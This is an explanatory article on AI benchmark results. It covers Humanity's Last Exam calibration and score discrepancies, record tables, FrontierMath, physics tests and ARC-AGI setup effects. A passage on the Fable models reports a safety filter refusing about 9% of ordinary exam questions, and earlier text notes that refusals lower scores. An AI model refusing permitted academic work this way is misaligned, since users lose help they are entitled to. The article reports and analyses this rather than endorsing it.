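| 95% | 60 | 15 (25%) | 70 |
| 70% | 30 | 6 (20%) | 50 |
| 30% | 10 | 2 (20%) | 10 |

The weighted average of the squared gaps is 0.6 × 4,900 + 0.3 × 2,500 + 0.1 × 100 = 3,700, and the square root is about 61 points. The plain average gap is 58. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, so it penalizes confident wrong answers the most.

In the *Nature* paper, GPT-4o had an error of 89% and GPT-5 an error of 50%. Part of that improvement follows automatically from GPT-5's higher accuracy. A model that always claimed to be 100% sure would have an error equal to its share of wrong answers, which would be 97% at GPT-4o's accuracy and 75% at GPT-5's. GPT-4o's error was 8 points below that level and GPT-5's was 25 points below, so GPT-5 had also become better at expressing doubt.

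Calibration varies a lot among newer models. The top entry on the current leaderboard has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The next two have nearly the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. The one with 51% is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its error would have been about 54% if its stated confidence had been 100% on every question, so users got hardly any warning of its mistakes.

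A low calibration error also doesn't mean that a model's confidence helps tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that got 25% of the questions right and gave a confidence of 25% every time would have an error of zero. The Brier score, a common measure for human forecasters, does penalise this. The marking rules also affect the calibration error. When a reply gives no confidence, HLE's judge records 100%, so a model that often leaves it out will look more overconfident than it is.

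### Same model, different score

Models that can't read images can take only the 2,158 text-only HLE questions. Some testers give every model just this subset. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* uses it to keep scores comparable.

Including the image questions made little difference at launch. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the full exam and 7.8% on the text questions. The gap can widen as scores rise. A model that got 50% of the text questions and 35% of the image questions right would score 47.9% overall, or 43.2% if a tester counted every image question as wrong.

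Tables often mix text-only scores with scores on the full test. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) kept text-only results in a separate table, but the main table may also include one. It lists Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 24.37% with a margin of error of 1.81 points. The margin for that score would be 1.68 points on the full 2,500 questions and 1.81 on the 2,158 text-only questions, which suggests that Kimi took only the text questions.

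Most reasoning models also have an effort setting that controls how long they think. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Opus 5 at 54.9% on its highest setting and 54.4% on the next one down. Claude Fable 5, with its Opus 4.8 fallback, leads with 55.5%. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.1 points, so these small differences don't reliably rank the results. Scores can differ much more between low and high effort.

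Failed attempts can also lower a score. LLM Reference's *HLE No Tools*, a page that collects published scores, repeats a note from Scale AI that a bug made 216 of the prompts for OpenAI's o1-pro fail, about 9% of the exam. Scale counted these as wrong answers, so o1-pro scored 8.1%. It would have scored 8.9% if they had been excluded. Refusals have the same effect. If a model would have solved half of the questions it refuses, refusing 6% of the exam lowers its score by three points.

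Users may not get the performance that testers measured, even when the model is nominally the same. Testers usually send questions through an API, which lets other software use the model directly, while most people use a chat product. Wang and colleagues sent the same prompts both ways to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They turned off tools where they could, and told Gemini not to search. All seven systems scored higher through the API, by 3.4 points on average. The largest average gap was 4.6 points, for GPT-5.4 Thinking. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, that model scored 19 points lower in the chat product.

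The rankings also changed, mostly where scores were close. On MMLU, where all the systems scored roughly 92% to 96%, the order in the API was almost unrelated to the order in the chat products. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat results by adding publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden instructions to their API prompts. This made the answers about as inconsistent as those in the chat products, but the accuracy gap barely changed. Companies don't disclose exactly which version of a model their chat products use, so differences between versions may explain some of the gap. The nine tests didn't include HLE, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

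Two testers can also get very different results for one model without any obvious reason. Anthropic reported 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the exam by Phan and colleagues, but their leaderboard lists 36.20%. Sampling error can't explain a gap of nearly 11 points, so the setups must have differed, perhaps in effort, token limit or prompt. Sometimes the company's figure is lower. Google reported 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, two points below the leaderboard's figure for the preview version.

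### Checklist for a published score

Published tables often leave out the details that would explain such gaps. Of the 14 no-tools scores that LLM Reference lists for HLE, 11 record neither the test setup nor who ran the test. Before comparing two scores, a reader should check:

1. Which questions the model answered. Besides the full HLE and its text-only subset, there is HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, and HLE-Rolling, an updated version in which the makers have replaced some easy questions with harder ones. A score on one of these can't stand in for a score on another.
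2. Whether the model had tools, and how many attempts lie behind each answer. A pass@1 score and a majority vote describe different systems.
3. How large the margin is. At a score of 50%, a single run has a margin of about 2 points on 2,500 questions, 3 points on 1,000, 7 points on 198 and 15 points on 40.
4. Who ran the test and which judge marked it. Two scores from the same tester are usually easier to compare than two companies' own figures.
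5. The effort setting and the token limit.
6. What happened to refusals, crashes and questions that another model answered.
7. Whether the score comes from the API or from the product that the reader would actually use.

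## How high do models score on Humanity's Last Exam?

The highest published score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) without tools is 60.9%, for Claude Fable 5.1. The software company Vellum lists that score among the results from Anthropic's launch of the model in September 2026. The best scores from outside testers are somewhat lower, at 54.8% on the leaderboard that Phan and colleagues keep with Scale AI and 55.5% in Artificial Analysis's tests on the text-only questions. When the exam came out in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%.

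### The record since January 2025

The table below shows the main increases in the highest score by any system and in the highest score by an ordinary model that anyone could use. The second record excludes Google's Deep Think, because it follows many lines of reasoning at once, and Anthropic's Mythos models, because Anthropic offers them only to vetted organisations.

Several 2025 figures come from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. Kellogg (2025) transcribed the scores for Gemini 3 Pro in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*. R&D World (2026) compiled the scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 from Anthropic's system cards and confirmed the 59% that many websites quote for Mythos 5. A dash means the published score table gives no detail.

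| Date | Model | Score | Questions | Setting | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | All 2,500 | — | Scale AI |
| Jun 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | All 2,500 | — | Scale AI |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | 25.4% | — | — | — |
| Aug 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 34.8% | — | Parallel reasoning | Google |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | All 2,500 | — | Scale AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 41.0% | — | Parallel reasoning | Google |
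| Feb 2026 | Deep Think, newer version | 48.4% | — | Parallel reasoning | Google |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | — | — | Google |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | All 2,500 | Vetted users only | Anthropic |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% | — | — | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | — | — | Anthropic |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | — | Vetted users only | Anthropic |
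| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | — | — | Anthropic |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | — | Up to a million tokens | Anthropic |

The exam first had 2,700 public questions. The final version, set in April 2025, has 2,500, and o1 scored 8.0% on it.

GPT-5, the newest model in the *Nature* paper's table, is missing here because its 25.3% wasn't a record by either definition. It topped Phan and colleagues' leaderboard in August 2025, but that leaderboard didn't include Grok 4's score, which was level with GPT-5's, or Deep Think's, which was more than nine points higher.

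The lead has changed quickly. In November 2025, according to the card that Kellogg transcribed, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5%, GPT-5.1 26.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 13.7%. Less than five months later, Anthropic had the highest score by a wide margin, but few people could use the model that achieved it.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to pass 50%, raising the record from 48.4% to 56.8%. The exam's makers had thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025, and Mythos Preview did so a little over three months after that date. Among publicly available models, Opus 4.8 came within 0.2 percentage points of 50% in May, a gap of about five questions on the full exam, and Fable 5 passed 50% in June.

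The online directory There's An AI For That gives a different history of the record because it mixes scores with and without tools. It ranks Kimi K2.6 first with 54.0% and lists Grok 4 Heavy at 44.4% as early as July 2025. A trend line through these scores would show almost no progress for the following seven months.

### The newest models have no published figure

The three leading companies have mostly stopped advertising their scores on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for its November 2026 models, reports Fable 5.2's score only with tools, at 74.2%. OpenAI also reported GPT-6 Astra's score only with tools. Google DeepMind's table for its two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, omits the exam. Anthropic's and Google's tables compare their models with GPT-6 Astra rather than the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

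The no-tools record of 60.9% is probably out of date. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scores 8.6 points higher than Fable 5.1 with tools, and at least some of that gain probably comes from the model itself. But the score with tools doesn't show what Fable 5.2 would score without them, because tools help some models more than others.

Developers of smaller or openly released models still report the no-tools score. LLM Reference lists 36.0% for Reflection's Beam 1.0, released in October 2026, which is about the same as Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 months earlier. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, from the same month as Beam 1.0, scored 43.4% on the text-only questions. The lowest score listed is 5.2%, for a model in Google's lightweight Gemma 4 family, which is less than o1 scored when the exam was new.

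### Companies' figures and outside tests

For five recent models, both the developer and an outside tester have published a score:

| Model | Developer | Outside tester | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 46.4% (Scale AI) | −2.0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 42.8% | 40.6% (Scale AI) | +2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% | 36.2% (Scale AI) | +10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 54.9% (Artificial Analysis) | +1.7 |
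| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 55.5% (Artificial Analysis) | +2.3 |

In four of the five cases the developer's figure is higher, usually by about two points. Developers may have chosen favourable settings, since they know their own models best, or the difference could be chance in a sample this small. Outside testers also disagree with one another. LayerLens' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Humanity's Last Exam* reports 40.6%, nearly six points below Scale AI's figure for the same model.

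Google and Scale AI both give Gemini 3 Pro 37.5%, but these are not independent results. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* explains that Google took the number from Scale AI's leaderboard. Google computed Deep Think's score itself, so the 48.4% for Deep Think and 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in its table come from different testers as well as different systems.

Scores may differ because different models judge the answers. Scale AI uses o3-mini, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge Mythos Preview's answers, according to a summary of the Mythos Preview system card. A stronger judge may accept equivalent formulas that o3-mini wrongly rejects, or it may be more lenient, perhaps especially towards a model from the same family. But the choice of judge is unlikely to explain the gap for Opus 4.7. If nothing else differed, Scale AI's judge would have had to reject 23% of the answers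 that Anthropic's accepted, and the exam's answers are too short for the judges to disagree that often.

Artificial Analysis leaves out the image questions, but that doesn't explain its lower figures either. If Anthropic tested Fable 5 on the full exam, as it did Mythos Preview, the model would have scored 57.8% on all 2,500 questions and 55.5% on the 2,158 without images. To do that, it would need to get about 72% of the image questions right, far above its score on the others.

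Refusals are a better explanation for the Fable models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and R&D World notes that their results match except where a safety filter is triggered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions in Artificial Analysis' test and scored 53%. If those refusals counted as wrong answers, the model was correct on 58% of the questions it answered, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. The later 55.5% includes answers from the fallback model. That score is more useful to customers, who will encounter the same filter, but 58% or 59% is closer to what the underlying model can do.

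These comparisons can't show whether models had seen the questions before. Scale AI warns, in a note that LLM Reference reproduces, that it tested o1-pro after the exam's release, when the model's developer already had access to the questions and solutions. The same is true of every model after o1 in the record table. Scores on the exam's private questions could show whether models had seen the public ones, but Phan and colleagues report none. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the rise from 8% to 60% would carry over to new questions of the same kind.

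### Has the rise slowed down?

From January 2025 to September 2026, the best score by a model working through a single line of reasoning rose from 8.0% to 60.9%. That is about 33 percentage points a year, but the pace varied a lot:

| Period | Best score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Jan to Nov 2025 | 8.0% to 37.5% | 36 |
| Nov 2025 to Apr 2026 | 37.5% to 56.8% | 50 |
| Apr to Sep 2026 | 56.8% to 60.9% | 10 |

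The burst and the lull both depend on counting Mythos Preview. Without the Mythos models, the record rises in smaller steps from 37.5% in November 2025 to 60.9% in September 2026. That is about 30 points a year, a mild slowdown from the earlier rate of 36 points a year. Mythos Preview belongs in a record of what AI companies can build, but not in one of what the public can use.

The testers also changed, from Scale AI at the start to Anthropic at the end. Scale AI's leaderboard avoids that problem by using the same questions and judge throughout. Its top score rose at 32 points a year until August 2025 and at 29 points a year from then until May 2026, when it reached 46.4%. It gained another 8.4 points by early December, a rate of 14 points a year. This is better evidence of a slowdown than the companies' own figures, though a leaderboard can also lag because its owners haven't yet tested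 the newest models.

Gains in points can shrink as scores rise even if models are improving just as quickly, because fewer questions remain and those tend to be the hardest. One way to allow for this is to measure the share of remaining errors removed in each period. Progress from April to September 2026 was slow by this measure too, as the best model's errors fell from 43.2% of the exam to 39.1%, a reduction of less than a tenth. Errors had fallen by about a third between January and November 2025, from 92% to 62.5%, and by almost another third in the next five months.

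Wrong answer keys may be part of the reason. If some official answers are wrong, even a perfect model will never score 100%, and progress will appear to stall well before that. Phan and colleagues intend researchers to move to HLE-Rolling when leading models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling", the level above which faults in the exam determine the score.

Anthropic's scores with tools were also nearly flat over the same months, going from 64.7% for Mythos Preview in April to 65.0% for Fable 5.1 in September. Fable 5.2 then reached 74.2% in November, so the exam still had room for a large gain. The slow summer of 2026 may have been a pause between generations of models, and a no-tools score for Fable 5.2 would help show whether it was.

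### What goes into the total

Scale AI's leaderboard and the companies' launch tables give only a model's total score, which can hide large differences between subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, so a model with a total of 60.9% could have got 80% of the mathematics right and about 48% of everything else, or half of the mathematics and about 68% of everything else.

o1's launch scores were 8.0% on the full exam and 7.8% on the text-only questions. Together they imply that it correctly answered about 33 of the 342 questions with images, or just under 10%. The scores give no sign that images made the exam harder for o1, but they are weak evidence about today's models, which get several times as many questions right.

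Question format should also affect scores, since a model that can rule out some options on a multiple-choice question has a fair chance of guessing right. The totals don't show a separate score for multiple-choice questions.

### HLE-Diamond

HLE-Diamond separates the exam's questions by type, with 500 on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. It accounts for 10% of the weight in version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

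With separate results for the two halves, a reader could see whether a new model had learned more facts or become better at working things out. But the halves are small, so at a score of 50%, each has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, and the difference between them has a margin of about 6.2 points. So a model that scored 52% on knowledge and 48% on reasoning might be equally good at both.

A score on HLE-Diamond also can't extend the record above. Suppose a model gets 60% of the original 2,500 questions right. If all 1,000 Diamond questions came from that set and were harder than average, the model might get 50% on them and 67% on the other 1,500. Its HLE-Diamond score would then look like a step backwards compared with scores from a year ago, although the model hadn't changed. If the selection had instead removed questions with doubtful answers, the score might go up.

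The Index can't substitute for an HLE-Diamond score either. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model 65 on the Index, the highest of 74 models. Ten more points on HLE-Diamond add only one point to the Index, so an Index of 65 is compatible with almost any plausible HLE-Diamond score. The 65 isn't a percentage of HLE questions, though readers could mistake it for one because it is close to the scores in the record table.

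### How would human experts do?

Some articles compare these scores with those of human experts. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, wrote that human experts still beat the best AI by more than 40 points on HLE, and gave Opus 4.7's 46.9% as the leading score without tools. These figures imply that experts score 87% or higher, which is consistent with the common claim that "experts score 90%". The AI score was out of date by November 2026. Experts at 87% would lead Fable 5.1, which scored 60.9%, by 26 points.

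The bigger problem is that there is no human score to compare against. Phan and colleagues describe a large gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but they tested only models. The review process didn't produce a human score either. Reviewers saw the official answers while judging whether questions were suitable, and they could skip checking an answer if it would take more than five minutes. Question writers presumably know the answers to their own questions, but they weren't tested on the exam.

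It also isn't clear who "experts" would be. The exam covers dozens of specialised subjects, and nobody is an expert in all of them. A mathematician who solved every mathematics question and none of the others would score 41%, which the best models passed by early 2026. A panel that gave each question to a specialist in exactly the right field would do far better, and people who say experts would score 90% probably have such a panel in mind. But the panel's score would depend heavily on how narrow the fields were, because a chemist who works on catalysts may know no more about the chemistry of ancient pigments than a well-read amateur.

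The closest thing to a measured comparison is GPQA, where specialists scored between 65% and 74% in their own fields, depending on how their mistakes are counted. HLE was meant to be harder than GPQA, so it would be surprising if experts scored 90% on it unless they had much more time or were much more closely matched to the questions.

An expert who answered every question correctly might not score 90%. Of the 99 physics questions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 16 had faulty official answers, so a physicist who got everything right would usually score about 84%. Other subjects may have fewer errors in their answer keys, but the 90% figure is a guess until someone gives the exam to specialists and publishes how many took it, in which fields, for how long and with what help.

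## Do tests of mathematics, physics and pattern-finding show the same rise?

Scores have risen on every well-known hard test of AI, but at very different speeds. The best no-tools score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) rose from 8.0% to 60.9% in 20 months. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in less than six months, partly because the test setup changed. Scores are also hard to compare across tests because models usually take GPQA Diamond and the ARC-AGI puzzles without tools, but can run code on FrontierMath and the newest physics tests.

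### Science questions and school contests

Companies normally report GPQA Diamond scores without tools, although OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra doesn't indicate whether the model had them. GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023, when the test was new, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% in September 2026. Correcting for lucky guesses among the four options makes the rise larger, from about 19% to about 95%.

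GPQA Diamond is little help in judging which leading model is best. The six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions out of 198. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3% to Claude Fable 5.1's 93.7%, but Fable is seven points ahead in the same table on Artificial Analysis' much broader index.

Companies report scores on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, both with and without code. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is easy and guessing rarely works. In April 2025, o4-mini scored close to full marks on that year's contest with Python. In November, Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0% without tools and 100% with code, according to the model card that Kellogg transcribed. Artificial Analysis now lists the 2025 contest among its legacy tests.

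The same models still did poorly on harder contest problems at that time. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, collected some of the hardest problems in a set called Apex. The same card lists 23.4% on Apex for Gemini 3 Pro, without specifying whether it had tools, and 1.6% or less for three other models. A score in the nineties on the AIME was therefore little help in predicting how a model would do on harder contest problems.

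### FrontierMath

Epoch AI lets models run code on FrontierMath, so the scores don't measure performance without tools. The model can write out its reasoning and run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each, but the prompt offers no web search. The model submits its answer as a short Python function. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* sets a limit of a million tokens per problem, including both what the model reads and what it writes. A model that reaches 660,000 tokens has to submit an answer in its next message.

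Code helps on this kind of problem because a model can compute the first few cases, find a pattern and test a conjectured formula before answering. But a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and 30 seconds of brute force won't solve many of these, so the model still has to choose what to compute.

When Glazer, Erdil and colleagues presented FrontierMath in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on June 12, 2026, with 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 research-level problems in Tier 4. Scores from before and after the revision aren't strictly comparable.

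The revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, of which 41 count toward the score because two are public. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in the same month, scored 87.8%, or 36 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 problems, in September. OpenAI's table also lists Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%, or 30 problems. The test separated these models in the summer of 2026, but it has little room to show further improvement because Astra missed only one problem.

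OpenAI has access to part of FrontierMath, which could cast doubt on Astra's score. Anthropic has no such access, so this can't explain Fable 5's score. Most of the rise would remain without OpenAI's models.

### Marking a proof

The tests described so far give credit for a final answer. On the earlier question about primes with a digit sum of 27, a lucky guess of zero would get full marks. A proof would have to explain why no such primes exist, and someone would have to check it. Marking proofs catches bad arguments that happen to reach the right answer, but it takes experts' time and produces borderline cases.

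The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, has six problems, and markers give up to seven points for each written solution. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and OpenAI's model had no tools. A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, as AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. A perfect score doesn't show whether a system used tools. The perfect scores are also only seven points higher than the 2025 scores, the value of a single problem.

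Research proofs are harder to mark than olympiad solutions. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes the June 2026 round of First Proof, in which mathematicians set ten research problems for AI systems. Paid experts met at Harvard for two days to judge the results. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and looked easy to repair, which is roughly the standard a journal uses when it accepts a paper with minor revisions.

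Some proofs were borderline, so the scores are ranges. The best system solved six or seven of the ten problems, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. One disputed proof moves the score by ten percentage points, more than the whole margin of error on HLE. The best system was built around the same ChatGPT model but could draw on a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when that model got stuck.

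Those results were soon out of date. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) noted in *TheoPhysEval* that by October, AI agents had solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI released that solution with a formal proof, written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Formal proofs remove the borderline cases. People only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, which is usually much less work than checking the argument.

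### Physics

On CritPt, the physics test by Zhu and colleagues, the best model without tools scored 5.7% at launch in September 2025. A second version now has 70 problems, and Artificial Analysis uses the 40 hardest. It allows tools, and an official server marks the answers. Scores on those 40 problems aren't comparable with the original scores, because tools should raise them and the harder selection should lower them.

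In TheoPhysEval, models could run code in both test conditions and also search the web in one, so it has no results without tools. Chandra and colleagues collected its 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields from fluid dynamics to quantum gravity, and estimate that a world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. Most of the problems extend a published result with known techniques, so they require care and expertise more than originality.

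One problem concerns a black string, a black hole stretched along an extra dimension. It asks for the Page time, roughly the moment when the radiation from the black hole starts to give back the information that fell in. An earlier paper worked out a similar case in five dimensions, but this problem is set in four. A solver has to find or remember the paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically, which is difficult at the end points. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, an openly released Chinese model, both used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them and got the wrong answer, even with web access.

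Chandra and colleagues supplied numerical values for the quantities in each problem, including some irrelevant ones, so that even a long formula would end in a number a program could mark. The five systems solved this many of the 50:

| Model | Code and web search | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
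| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

No model solved the last problem, which gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. The person who set the problem had an easier task because they started from the equation. Astra failed three more problems without web search than with it, and wrongly declared two of those three impossible. Each model took the test only once per condition, so a difference of three problems could be due to chance. GLM did better without web search, mostly because it made a sign error early in a chain of linked problems when it had web search.

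Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, yet most models did nearly as well when they couldn't look the papers up. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The code-only results are therefore evidence of what the models know, but they don't measure how well the models would calculate without code.

Chandra and colleagues' test is only two months old, so it can't measure a rise yet. The nearest comparison is with the launch score on CritPt, from thirteen months earlier. After reading both sets of problems, they judged their own to be more advanced on average, which would make the improvement very large. But that was only an impression, and the models they tested could use code. They also say that marking errors may have lowered scores on some older physics tests. Models have clearly improved a great deal at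 physics calculations, but nobody can tell from these two tests by how many points.

### Puzzles with no instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designs its ARC-AGI tests so that knowing facts doesn't help. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models usually take this test without tools.

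In an invented task of this type, the first grid of each pair contains several grey shapes with different numbers of holes, and a small strip in one corner that matches numbers of holes with colours. In the second grid, each shape whose number of holes is on the strip has taken the matching colour, and the other shapes have disappeared. The solver has to realise that the strip is a key, and that a shape's colour depends on its number of holes, not its size or position. The new grid has a different key, so reusing the old colours would give the wrong answer.

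People take about five minutes on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). When *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) appeared in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports 54%, at $30 per task, for a system by the company Poetiq that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's solutions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on November 17.

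Part of that rise may come from training on similar puzzles. Models receive ARC-AGI grids as numbers, and the foundation noticed Gemini 3 Deep Think writing in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC-AGI. The foundation believes that leading models have trained on many similar puzzles, intentionally or not. A company can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and learn from the successful attempts, all without seeing the private test.

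ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with games, and the foundation gives models no tools in its standard test. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the player has to experiment to find out what each key does, which coloured blocks are dangerous and what completes a level. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

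The score depends on how quickly the player learns as well as on whether it wins. If a human baseline player needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the level score is

(h/a)²,

with a cap a little above 100%. A model that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 would get 1%. In practice, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the last is worth a third of the marks and the first only a fifteenth.

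The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scores 100% therefore does much better than an ordinary person playing these games for the first time.

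When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next generation, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. In July, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

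### What a change of setup did to the scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored its 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The setups differ in what the model can remember, and neither gives it outside tools.

A game can take hundreds of actions, and the model thinks before each one. In the setup OpenAI examined in July, the software deleted this hidden reasoning after every action, leaving the model only its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software dropped the oldest moves too. A person playing under these rules would have to work out the game again before every move, using only their notes and the moves still on record.

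OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and it replaced old history with a summary instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games went from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated only a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize then ran GPT-6 Astra both ways itself, on games that aren't public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each effort setting:

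| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory mattered far more than effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapted setup and no extra reasoning than with the standard setup at maximum effort. On the standard setup, low effort unexpectedly did worse than none. This may be because a model with hidden reasoning switched off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the software keeps, while a model on low effort does some of that work in hidden reasoning, which the software discards.

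The setup can also reverse a ranking. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, nearly nine points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. But in ARC Prize's results table, which uses the adapted score for OpenAI's models, Astra leads Fable by 100% to 97.7%.

ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it gives every company's model the same simple interface, and because it thinks a truly general AI should manage with such an interface. That is a good reason to use the setup to compare companies, though the comparison then partly measures how well a model takes notes. The adapted score seems to better measure whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, since human players are allowed to remember what they were thinking. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

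Other changes of setup deserve more suspicion. Before the launch, researchers wrote special software for three of the public games, and the foundation tried it on others. With the software, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, so the software contained a strategy for certain games rather than a general ability. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third setup where it could run code. In tu93 it wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and predicting the patrols. ARC Prize treats the score from this setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

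### Which tests still separate the leading models?

The table compares the rises. The FrontierMath row moves from the original problems to the harder Tier 4, which makes the improvement look smaller, but the corrections to the answer keys make it look larger.

| Test | Tools | Early score | Recent score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Usually none | 39% (Nov 2023) | 96.0% (Sep 2026) | 34 |
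| FrontierMath | Code | Under 2% (Nov 2024) | 97.6% (Sep 2026) | 22 |
| HLE | None | 8.0% (Jan 2025) | 60.9% (Sep 2026) | 20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Usually none | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (Nov 2026) | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | None | 0.5% (Mar 2026) | 70.3% (Nov 2026) | 8 |

Scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost zero to almost full marks in under two years. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 did so in less than six months, if results from the adapted setup count. HLE scores started similarly low and have had about as much time to rise as those on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2, but the best score without tools is still near 60%.

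Steady improvement in general ability could explain both the sudden jumps on puzzles and the slower gains on other tests. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, and the leading score on it has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If a test's questions all require about the same level of ability, models fail nearly all of them until they reach that level and then pass nearly all of them. HLE's questions cover dozens of fields and vary widely in difficulty, so its score should rise more gradually. Some of its questions also have wrong official answers, which limits how high the score can go.

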